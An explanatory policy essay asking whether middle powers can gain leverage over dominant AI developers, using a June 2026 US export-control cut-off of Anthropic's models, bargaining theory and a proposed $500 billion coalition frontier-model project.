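# Can AI labs or states gain influence over a dominant AI developer by building their own capability?

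## Who depends on whom for frontier AI, and what counts as influence

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given date. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest of them, and most users never have a copy. A bank in Osaka, for example, sends a request over the internet to the developer's computers and receives an answer. The developer can stop answering, and the United States government can order it to stop. Other governments and smaller AI companies are therefore subject to decisions they do not make. Some hope to influence those decisions by building something of their own, such as a competing model or a part that the American companies need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Britain tried something similar with nuclear weapons, and European countries with satellites. In June 2026, several governments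 found that they had little to bargain with in AI.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, a programme that lets outside organisations use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find security holes in important software. About 50 partners had joined in April. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. The following week Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5, and a more restricted version for the general public, Fable 5.

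On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

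The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department extended that regulation to cover every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

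It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, points out that the user never sees the model's weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training), and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government would probably reply that users can distill the model by training a second one on a very large number of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules already exempt compiled software handed to a foreigner inside the United States, even though a patient programmer can reverse-engineer it.

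The letter gave no details of the reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that account. Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau issued the letter, said in remarks quoted by S&P Global that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and "wasn't based on a phone call".

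Leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met at Évian-les-Bains in France a few days later. The EU said the order underlined its need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister spoke of the risk of relying on a few American firms, as Semafor reported in *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described allies arriving unsettled. The French technology site Clubic gives the fullest account of the talks in *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. President Macron warned that if Washington could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too. Several delegations and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies, but they left without an agreement. Clubic also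 reports, without giving a source, that Washington refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for a British exemption.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 his second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations it could now serve as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

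OpenAI had meanwhile faced something similar. On June 26 it released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 partners, each approved by the US government (The Next Web, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI describes this as a short-term step taken at the government's request and objects to such a process becoming "the long-term default". *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says that the government barred the public release and later lifted that restriction too. In either case, foreign customers outside the initial group had to wait for access.

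The June cut-off order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. The foreign partners in Glasswing therefore lost the newest generation but probably kept the older Mythos Preview. Some retellings make the cut-off broader than it was.

### A company and a government

It is convenient to speak of "the dominant developer", meaning whoever controls the strongest AI systems and can decide who uses them. In June that was two actors, and they disagreed about foreigners. (A weaker partner, in the same vocabulary, is a state, company or coalition that depends on the leader and wants to affect its decisions.)

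Shortly before the G7, Anthropic brought in organisations from more than 15 countries and planned to add more. At the meeting, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei asked the leaders not to fragment, probably because foreign governments and firms are customers, and a government that fears being cut off may pay for an alternative.

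The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the other view on social media the day after the order. "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation," she wrote, ending with a dig at Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Her post listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security the government was putting first, although allied governments had just lost access. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. The British broadcaster LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

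A partner can be valuable to the company but matter very little to the officials who control access. Britain may be an example. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and Anthropic cited that work in its defence. If Clubic is right about Starmer's request, this work did not get Britain an exemption from the Commerce Department.

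The procedure made such an outcome more likely. Kessler noted that an is-informed letter, unlike a decision on a licence application, needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments. This meant that nobody responsible for relations with allies had to be consulted. In *The Moonshot* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the motive was domestic cybersecurity, that export controls were the most powerful tool available, and that officials never seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage". This is his interpretation, and he cites no insider for it. It fits the sequence of events, though, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain influence by becoming useful, because usefulness affects a decision only if the people making it take it into account.

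Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describe an improvised licensing regime with no published rules and no appeal. A foreign government trying to qualify under such a regime does not know whom to persuade or what would count in its favour.

### The countries on the outside

In this debate, a middle power is an advanced economy other than the United States and China that has no developer at the frontier, though usage varies. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, counts the EU as one, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. India is an advanced economy only in a loose sense, but it shares the predicament, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi voiced the same worry as Macron at Évian.

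ECFR estimated in early 2026 that the United States and China together have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. It counted 73 cutting-edge models released in 2024 by those two countries and 13 by everyone else, which gives the two countries about 85% of the total. The model count is two years old, which is a long time in this field. Winter-Levy, writing in October 2026, gives no new percentages but describes a similar concentration, with American companies producing the most powerful models and the two countries holding a large share of top researchers, computing power and investment.

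Both of ECFR's figures combine the United States and China, so they do not measure dependence on American companies alone. The count of models also does not measure quality, so a country could account for several of the 13 and still have none that its banks or army would choose over an American model. Company valuations are another rough measure of the gap. Semafor reported in June that Mistral, France's leading AI company, was in talks to raise funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly one fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value.

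Winter-Levy distinguishes middle powers that are deeply embedded in the supply chains of frontier AI from those that mainly feel its effects. A country that makes equipment for chip factories can withhold it, while a country that only rents the finished model can complain or stop paying.

### Access, hearing, say and veto

Politicians often talk about "a seat at the table", which covers several quite different things. Four degrees of influence are worth keeping apart.

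Access means being allowed to use or test a system. A foreign water company that scans its software with Mythos Preview has access and may want nothing more.

A hearing means that the leader consults the partner. The delegations that raised the trusted-partner idea with Lutnick at Évian got something like a hearing, but it came after the decision they were complaining about.

A partner has a say if it changes a decision. Britain, for example, would have had a say if Washington had granted it an exemption because Starmer asked for one.

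A veto is the power to block. The Commerce Department had one over Anthropic's dealings with foreigners throughout those 18 days, and no foreign government had a comparable power. To have a veto, a foreign state would need to control something the leader cannot do without and be willing to withhold it.

The degrees rise in that order, but a partner can have a lot of one and none of the next. The trusted-partner status would have been an example. It would have made access more orderly, but its holder would have had no part in deciding who kept it. Clubic observes that Washington would still have defined the status and could have revoked it alone.

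A say is the hardest of the four to establish after the fact, because it requires showing that the leader would otherwise have decided differently. Allies protested in mid-June, and the controls were gone by the end of the month. But more than 120 security specialists had also written to the Commerce Department in protest, a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), had raised questions from Congress on June 18, and an Anthropic customer had sued on June 23. Anthropic was pressing for the models' return throughout. The first relief then went to American organisations, which suggests that domestic concerns mattered most. The timing of the allies' protest is not enough evidence to credit them with a say.

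Influence over the leader also differs from independence of it, and the June reactions mixed the two. Macron was trying to influence the Americans when he warned them what they stood to lose, while the EU's call for technological sovereignty was about needing them less. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, also argued for independence when he said at Évian that the main question for countries outside the United States was control over their own AI supply chain. A state could achieve that control completely, run its hospitals and ministries on its own models, and still have no effect on what Anthropic releases or what the Commerce Department forbids. Independence may be enough if the worry is being cut off, but not if the worry is what the leader's systems will do to the rest of the world, since a country bears those effects whether or not it is a customer.

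### What a weaker partner can build

Three kinds of capability recur in proposals for middle powers. A country or coalition can build a rival model, which gives it an alternative to the leader's and gives the leader a competitor. It can supply something the leader needs, ideally at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that the buyer cannot continue if they withhold the product. Or it can develop expertise the leader wants, such as skill in testing models for dangerous abilities. The alternative is to build none of these and buy access, accepting the dependence and spending the money on using AI well. Much of the case for buying depends on the "frontier premium", the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap or open ones.

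The people who recommend these courses disagree about how the leader would behave at least as much as about technology. ECFR wants middle powers to pool their money and build, because it regards a special relationship with either superpower as an opening for coercion. Winter-Levy thinks a position at a chokepoint could make Washington reluctant to cut a partner off, which makes it worth having in almost any future and most valuable if the gap between models is wide and progress is fast. Leicht also regards leverage and access deals as the best hope, but doubts they would hold in the worst case. "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration," he writes, and if that is so, a country that cannot do without frontier AI has to own some. He estimates a coalition would need around $500 billion over four years to try to build it.

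## How capability becomes bargaining power

The disagreement between Leicht and Winter-Levy rests on a general question about when one party's need for something gives another party power over the first. Sociologists and economists have studied this question for decades, mostly with examples from outside AI, such as playmates and wage disputes, and some of their answers are simple enough to quantify.

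### Wanting something and having nowhere else to get it

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. In his theory, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives counts, so a substitute that A cannot afford hardly reduces its dependence. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, and is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. This power may go unnoticed until B asks for something A does not want to give.

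On this definition, Canada depends more on Anthropic the more its banks and hospitals want the newest models and the fewer comparable alternatives they have. Anthropic depends on Canada for some revenue, but it has many other customers. Canada's AI spending gives it power over Anthropic only if it makes Anthropic want something from Canada more, or leaves Anthropic with fewer other places to get it.

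The definition also leaves out technical quality. Emerson thinks a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder mainly because good pitchers are harder to find, rather than because the pitcher does more for the team. Likewise, a superb team of model testers has little influence over an AI company that could hire any of a dozen others nearly as good.

An unequal relationship can become more equal in four ways, and proposals for middle powers draw on all of them. The weaker side can place less value on what the stronger side provides, as a country would by deciding that older models were good enough for its ministries. It can find another source, which is the argument for a rival model. It can make itself more valuable to the stronger side. Emerson was thinking mainly of prestige, because the giver loses little by granting it and many people value it highly, but useful expertise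 would have the same effect. Finally, the weaker parties can combine so that the stronger one cannot play them off against each other.

In Emerson's account, people form a coalition only when they deal with the other side as a single party. Two children who tire of a bossy playmate and start playing together have found another source of company, but they have not yet formed a coalition. European countries that share a model but negotiate separately with Washington are likewise not a coalition, and the leader can still offer one of them a better deal to leave the others.

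The weaker side can also revise its values until the stronger side's demands hurt less, which Emerson calls "cost reduction." This leaves the balance of power unchanged. A ministry that comes to accept foreign control after a cut-off may be less troubled by it, but it is just as exposed to another cut-off.

### Leaving and complaining

Emerson held that finding another source always helps the weaker side, but the economist Albert Hirschman was less sure. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people let down by a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice.

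Being able to leave (exit) can make complaints (voice) more effective, since the other side has something to lose by ignoring them. President Macron's warning at Évian combined the two. But exit can also replace voice, as in Hirschman's example of public schools. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, officials lose their most persistent critics and may welcome this. Similarly, a government that moves its hospitals and ministries onto a domestic model has less reason to argue about what Anthropic releases, and the US government might be relieved to face fewer objections.

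In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, members of an organisation can spend resources to gain the capacity to take part in setting its policy, which gets them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. Voice is therefore worth little to members whose departure would not hurt the organisation. The model is less suited to another of Hirschman's observations, that people who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise. The governments that complained in June had no comparable alternative, which weakened their threat to leave but probably gave them more reason to complain together.

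### Splitting the gain from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that economists still use for how two sides divide the gains from a deal. A deal is worth making if the two sides together get more from it than the sum of their fallbacks, and that extra amount is the surplus. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes Nash's solution as the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If value can pass freely between them, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus.

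Suppose the leader can earn 100 without the coalition (in billions of dollars a year, say), the coalition can get 10 without the leader, and a deal between them would be worth 130 in total. The surplus is 130 − 100 − 10 = 20, so each side gains 10, leaving the coalition with 20 and the leader with 110. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 = 100, compared with 12 × 8 = 96 if the coalition had gained 12 and the leader 8.

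An even split also has some intuitive appeal. The economist Rasmusen, who derives an even split in a different way, points out that the side with the bigger share loses more if the talks collapse, so it has less reason to be tough.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Leader's fallback | Coalition's fallback | Joint total | Coalition gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 130 | 20 | 110 |
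| Coalition has a better fallback | 100 | 20 | 130 | 25 | 105 |
| Coalition adds more to the deal | 100 | 10 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Leader finds a substitute | 120 | 10 | 130 | 10 | 120 |
| Leader underrates the capability | 100 | 10 | 115 (believed) | 12.5 (offered) | 102.5 (expected) |

If the coalition improves its fallback by 10, perhaps by building a rival model, it gets only 5 more from the deal. If the improvement cost 8 and the deal goes ahead, the coalition loses 3, because the leader does not reimburse it. If the talks fail, the coalition keeps the full 10. Much of the value of a better fallback is therefore that the coalition depends less on the deal, and a government that counts only the improvement in its terms will undervalue it.

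When the coalition's capability adds 20 to what it and the leader can do together, each side gains 10. The leader then has a reason to want the coalition to build that capability, and might help pay for it. In the previous case, the leader lost 5 because the coalition had a better alternative, so the leader has a reason to obstruct that kind of capability.

Substitution hurts the coalition more. If the leader learns to make the coalition's component itself, or finds another supplier, its fallback rises to 120 and there is no surplus left to divide. The coalition then gets only the 10 it could have had alone, even though its component works as well as before.

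In the last case, the leader thinks the joint total is only 115, which implies a surplus of 5. It offers the coalition its fallback plus half of that surplus, or 12.5. The true total is still 130, so if the coalition accepts, the leader keeps 117.5, more than if it had judged the total correctly. A leader therefore has a motive to understate the value of a deal, whatever it privately believes. The coalition could hold out for 20, but a leader that sincerely believes the total is 115 will give no more than 15, because above that it expects to do better alone. Both sides would then lose a deal that would have left each of them 10 better off.

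### Why a weak rival model may buy no leverage

A party's "fallback" could mean what it has while talks continue or what it would have after leaving them for good. These can have quite different effects.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or waits and makes a counteroffer. Both would rather have their share sooner. Each side can work out what the other would get by refusing, and offers just enough to make refusal pointless, so they agree at once. If each round of delay shrinks the prize by a tenth, the side that offers first gets about 53% of it. That advantage disappears as the rounds become shorter, leaving two equally patient sides with an even split.

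In the example, two patient sides would divide the surplus of 20 equally. If the coalition could leave for an alternative worth 8 more than its present position, the split would not change. The coalition would get 10 by staying, so the leader knows it will not leave for 8 and can ignore the threat. If the alternative were worth 12 more, the coalition would leave unless the leader matched it. The leader therefore offers 12, which is just enough to stop the coalition from leaving, and keeps the other 8. Treating the alternative as the fallback in Nash's formula would wrongly predict that the coalition gets 14 in the first case and 16 in the second.

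Economists had often made that substitution. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two methods using people who were bargaining, and the prediction that a weak outside option is irrelevant performed well against the conventional one. This is some evidence about how people respond to an empty threat, but negotiations between governments are very different from a bargaining experiment.

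Applied to AI, this is a formal argument that a weak rival model may give its owners no leverage. If a coalition would use its own model only after a break with the dominant developer, and would then be worse off than under the deal on offer, building the model doesn't improve its terms. Improving the model adds nothing to those terms until using it would be better than accepting the deal, after which any further gain is reflected in full. Spending half of Leicht's $500 billion might therefore give the coalition no influence, though it could still provide insurance against a cut-off.

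Nash's split also applies when two sides want to settle because they are impatient or because negotiations might break down. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) show in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome approaches this split as either pressure becomes very small between one offer and the next, but the appropriate fallback differs. If delay is the main worry, the fallback is what each side receives while they are still negotiating, such as the income of a company and its workers during a strike. If the main worry is that something outside the talks will end them, the fallback is what each side would have afterwards.

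A rival model that already runs in a country's hospitals therefore counts even if it is mediocre, because it makes waiting easier. The same model may not count if it sits unused in a laboratory, but it begins to if a third party could end the relationship, as the Commerce Department did in June. Binmore and colleagues calculate how much it counts by multiplying the model's value after a breakdown by b/(b + r), where b is the rate of breakdown and r is the rate at which the coalition discounts the future. If the two rates are equal, half of the value counts. A model worth 8 after a breakdown then works like a fallback of 4, and the coalition gets 12 of the 20 instead of 10, assuming that the leader is no better or worse off after a breakdown than it was during the talks. The June order may therefore have made weak rival models more useful in bargaining than they were in May.

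These results depend on the bargaining rules. In the version above, a party must listen to an offer before it leaves, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Avner Shaked studied markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone, and a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. In those markets, "this is my final offer" can be either a believable threat or an empty one if both parties are rational. Binmore and his co-authors are also worried that a model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reaches strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

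### Making a capability and a threat believable

In the underrating case, persuading the leader can be a better use of the coalition's effort than improving its fallback. Raising the leader's belief from 115 to 130 would bring the coalition another 7.5 without any change to what it has built. A better fallback could not get the coalition as much from the deal while the leader still believed the figure was 115, because the leader would then concede at most 15, only 2.5 more than its offer.

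A partner gains little by saying its capability is good, since a partner with a poor one would say the same. A demonstration is harder to fake, especially on a problem the leader chose. For example, a government laboratory that claims it can find dangerous abilities in AI models could ask a developer to hide one in a test model, then try to find it. Evidence from a third party also helps if that party has nothing to gain from the deal. All such evidence has to reach the people who decide. Anthropic knew what Britain's AI Security Institute had contributed to the testing of Fable 5, but there is no sign that this affected the officials who wrote the June order.

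Demonstrating a capability is risky when the thing on offer is knowledge. A tester that describes a flaw in a model's safeguards proves its skill, but the developer can then fix the flaw without giving the tester anything in return. The developer may also learn enough to copy the method, which would leave it better off without a deal. A partner can limit these risks by showing results while withholding the technique, or by offering something the developer needs again for each new model. Physical supplies and weapons are easier to demonstrate safely. Britain, for example, hoped that a bomb of its own would change American minds.

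A threat also has to be believable. Suppose that in the starting case the coalition demands 25 and says it will otherwise walk away. The leader offers 18. Walking away would leave the coalition with 10, which is 8 less than the offer, so the leader can treat the ultimatum as what Binmore and colleagues call "mere bombast". The threat works only if the coalition would still want to carry it out after the leader refused its demand, or if it has made itself unable to back down.

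The strategist Thomas Schelling stressed how difficult it is to bind oneself. A government could pass a law that bans foreign models from its ministries unless certain conditions hold, or sign a long contract with another supplier. But parliaments can repeal laws, and the dominant developer knows this. A commitment that does bind is also dangerous. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, bargainers commit to positions without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Sometimes neither does, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make deadlock less likely.

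Washington also has trouble making its threats credible. Before June, it was only speculation that the government might cut allies off from American models. It has now done so, which makes a new threat more credible, but it withdrew the controls after 18 days, which may suggest that the policy was too damaging to keep up for long.

### Friends inside Washington

The analysis so far treats the leader as a single bargainer with one valuation, but weaker parties may also gain influence through groups inside it. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane observed that weak countries relying on American protection during the Cold War often had more influence in Washington than their strength would suggest. He attributed much of this influence to their ties inside American politics. Besides negotiating with the government as a whole, they cultivated particular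 agencies that wanted something from them and appealed to interest groups and public opinion. An ally with supporters in the Pentagon could rely on them to argue part of its case to the rest of the government.

Keohane studied junior allies' influence on the United States from the American side. James, in *Influencing the United States*, updates Keohane's account from the allies' side and groups their tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and political and institutional "bonding". Long, in *Small States, Great Power?*, uses the term "derivative power" for what a small state obtains through its relationship with a great power, as distinct from its intrinsic power and the collective power it gains with others.

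Keohane's account competes with the bargaining account because the two lead to different predictions. If influence comes from bargaining, a partner's influence should rise and fall with what it can supply or withhold. If Keohane is right, a country with modest technology and well-placed friends could have more influence than one with an excellent laboratory and no friends, and it would make sense to spend less on computing power and more on staff in Washington.

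The events of June are weak evidence for Keohane's argument. Much of the pressure on the Commerce Department came from inside the United States, and the first organisations to get relief were also domestic. The form of the order also bypassed the departments most likely to speak for the allies. But domestic users may have received relief first because cutting them off did the most damage to the United States, which would be an ordinary bargaining explanation.

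The two accounts are partly compatible. In practice, different offices within the leader make their own valuations of what a partner offers. An energy department might prize a foreign testing laboratory that a trade official has never heard of, and a friend in the department can tell the official about it. A partner with nothing that any office wants would have a harder time making such friends.

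### What the arithmetic leaves out

An even split assumes that both sides are equally patient. In Rubinstein's model the more patient side gets more, and when offers follow each other quickly, the coalition's share of the surplus is the leader's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the leader discounts a year's delay at 10% and the coalition at 30%, the coalition gets a quarter of the surplus, or 5 of the 20. If each side instead loses a fixed amount for every week of delay, the side that loses less can take nearly everything. It is unclear which side would be more patient in AI. A country without the latest models may be impatient because it could fall further behind each month and its ministers face elections. But a company with competitors close behind it cannot wait long for a part either, so a supplier might get more for the part than its ordinary price.

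The models also don't explain failed negotiations well. Nash assumed that both bargainers were "highly rational" and could accurately compare their own desires, and in Rubinstein's standard case such bargainers settle immediately. But the delegations at Évian went home without an agreement. Economists usually explain such failures by supposing that each side is unsure what the other wants. That is reasonable, but officials can also be wrong about what their own country needs. A formula based on their beliefs may then correctly predict an offer that leaves both countries worse off.

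Politics causes more trouble for the arithmetic, partly because it adds parties. Rubinstein's result holds for two bargainers, but in Shaked's example, where three take turns proposing a division, any division can be a rational outcome as long as a share in the next round is worth at least half of what it is worth now. In June there were at least three parties, since Anthropic and the Commerce Department wanted different things and either could stop foreigners from using the models. With so many possible outcomes, the arithmetic is a better guide to which changes help a weaker partner than to how much that partner will get. It can be wrong even about which changes help if the officials in charge ignore the partner's contribution, as Leicht believes they did in June, or care more about a quarrel with Anthropic than about anything a foreign coalition could add to the total.

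## The case for building a rival frontier model

Within days of the June cut-off, Leicht published an estimate of what a group of middle powers would need to build a frontier model. He called himself a sceptic and still doubted that it would happen. He expected some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to see the requirements as proof that the idea was absurd. But a country that decides the project is too expensive remains as exposed as it was before.

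### Why a country might need its own

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that the best AI systems will determine economic and military strength, so nobody can make up the difference with second-best models. Leicht even imagines frontier systems that threaten the state's monopoly on violence. The second is that the US government can withdraw access whenever it likes, and that no contract, alliance or commercial interest reliably prevents this. If both are true, a country without a frontier model depends on access that it could lose at any time. It will also struggle to influence those who own one, because it has nothing comparable to offer and cannot do without their models.

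Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar case in a June interview. He warned Europeans that without their own AI, even their ability to defend themselves would depend on what others allowed them to have (Boursorama, *IA*, 2026). Gomez sells AI to governments with this worry, but the June order gave those governments a reason to take it seriously.

Leicht claims that people dispute only the argument's premises, not its logic, and he has disputed the premises himself. The objections are that a fast follower, a developer that stays a steady few months behind the frontier, might be good enough, that diplomacy might work, or that a different kind of AI might let latecomers catch up. He thinks the evidence increasingly counts against these hopes.

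The logic is also open to dispute. Leicht says that any reasonable country would conclude that it needs a frontier model "however high the costs", but his premises show only how valuable success would be. The decision also depends on the chance of success, which he does not estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lasting cut-off and a 50% chance that the project works. The project would then have a 10% chance of preventing the damage, so at $500 billion it would break even only if a cut-off would cost its members $5 trillion, ignoring any income from the model. That figure may seem plausible to someone who accepts the first premise, but not to someone who expects cheaper models to remain nearly as useful. The two chances are also connected, since a project that looked likely to succeed would give Washington a new reason to cut its members off.

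### New methods or more computing power

ECFR proposed a "capability club" in February, before the cut-off. The club's first priority would be guaranteed access to frontier AI, both for productivity and for protection against cyberattacks. ECFR thinks building a frontier model is the more secure way to get that access, but that catching up would probably cost too much for any one member. It therefore wants the EU to bring middle powers together to share the cost.

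The club would look for ways to build advanced AI that differ from the current American approach. One candidate is AI that can act in the physical world, which would be useful for robots. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative meant to attract funding and the backing of 30 leading researchers. ECFR hopes other countries will set up their own initiatives and connect them. Together these could become a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Members would also share computers. A country outside the EU could help fund the EU's planned AI Gigafactories, large computing centres for training models, and let Europeans use its own machines in return.

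Leicht would include some of these research bets in a broad portfolio, but he calls them long shots. If a better method exists, he thinks an American company with far more computing power and talent will probably find it first. ECFR partly concedes the point about computing, because it expects that even a cheaper method would have to follow "scaling laws", the tendency of models to improve as developers use more data and computing power. ECFR gives no budget for the club as a whole, which makes the proposal harder to assess.

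Leicht's project would copy what American developers do. He accuses the European Commission of watering down the Gigafactories and the frontier initiative until neither was ambitious, and he thinks doing the same to a frontier project would ruin it. In his view, a coalition willing to pay for only half of the project should not start it.

### Members, a company and its envoys

Leicht thinks no single government could pay for the project or resist American pressure against it. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely partners at short notice. Europe has the money and the industry, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres.

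Britain, Japan and South Korea would add a great deal. Britain has technical talent and a capable state, and the other two have important positions in semiconductor supply. Leicht doubts that any of them would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees, but he would leave the invitation open and charge latecomers more. ECFR is considerably more optimistic about membership and includes all three in its club, along with India. To discourage defection, each member of Leicht's coalition would irrevocably commit most of its contribution at the start. Other interested countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

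The coalition would set up a company much like Anthropic or OpenAI, which Leicht says is the only kind of organisation known to produce frontier models. About seven founders would lead the company, which would have offices in several cities. It would buy firms such as Cohere and Mistral for their staff, data and technology, but would not keep their structures or brands. Leicht's reason is that these firms have not come close to the frontier, and that top researchers would not join what many of them see as a continuation of failed players.

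Each government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with a team of policy experts. The czar would explain the engineers' needs to the government and warn the engineers when they were about to do something politically unacceptable. Leicht models these teams on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. He wants them to stay out of the technical work so that bureaucracy does not slow it down, but he thinks the project could easily lose political support without them.

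Member governments would pay most of the cost for the first four years. In return they would own the company, an arrangement Leicht compares to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. They could later sell part of their stake if the company succeeded. A member that left early would lose its stake.

### Half a trillion dollars

The figures below are estimates by one analyst, Leicht. He says he is not an expert on semiconductors or data centres and that his numbers there might be "off by a lot", though he is reasonably confident about the order of magnitude.

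| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, which need 5–6 gigawatts |
| Interim computing | 25 | Supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open |
| Energy | 13 | 3 for running costs and 10 for the grid and power generation |
| Staff | 65 | Founders, researchers and engineers |
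| Existing AI companies | 25 | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Access to other developers' coding systems for 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Energy subsidies and payments to affected people and regions |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Computing accounts for more than half of the total. Blackwell is a generation of AI chips from the American company Nvidia, and 5–6 gigawatts is about the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht's benchmark is the computing capacity one major American developer currently has scheduled. The coalition would need less capacity to serve customers because it would have fewer of them, but it might need more for research.

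Sceptics of such sums often point to Chinese models whose final training run reportedly cost only a few million dollars. Leicht replies that the final run is a small part of the work. A developer also needs computing power for experiments beforehand, increasingly expensive training afterwards, and AI agents that help with the research. Even renting this capacity is expensive. He says Anthropic pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for one cluster, and at that rate the interim budget would last 20 months.

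The estimate works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre. A 25% error in that price would change the total by about $70 billion, more than the staff budget.

Some of Leicht's smaller figures do not quite follow from his assumptions. He allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but their pay would total $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for the running cost of energy may be too low. Data centres that draw 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, so his figure would cover about one year at full power. Both discrepancies are small compared with the cost of the chips.

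Most of the staff budget, about $40 billion, would go to some 3,000 technical employees, or more than $3 million a year each. Leicht argues that pay must be this high because the coalition has no stock market listing, so it must pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. It must also compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving their current employers, which he expects to cost at least another $10 billion.

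Leicht describes the $80 billion for political compensation as "effectively a package of bribes". It would protect households and industry from higher energy prices, compensate people the project harms, and pay regions to accept data centres. He argues that some governments are considering this kind of spending anyway. The compensation is still a sixth of the budget, and it would go to people who might otherwise vote to end the project.

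The $500 billion estimate also leaves out most of the cost of staying at the frontier. If things go well, Leicht expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the leaders, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He says the frontier model "helps for about three months", after which the company needs a better one. American developers can pay for their next model partly from sales. The coalition's first customers would be its own governments and businesses with high security needs, and Leicht thinks members might have to use protectionist measures to bring in others. He expects the subsidies to continue for the foreseeable future.

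### Starting with American chips and American agents

The project is supposed to end dependence on the United States, but at first it would need American chips, American software and people from American companies.

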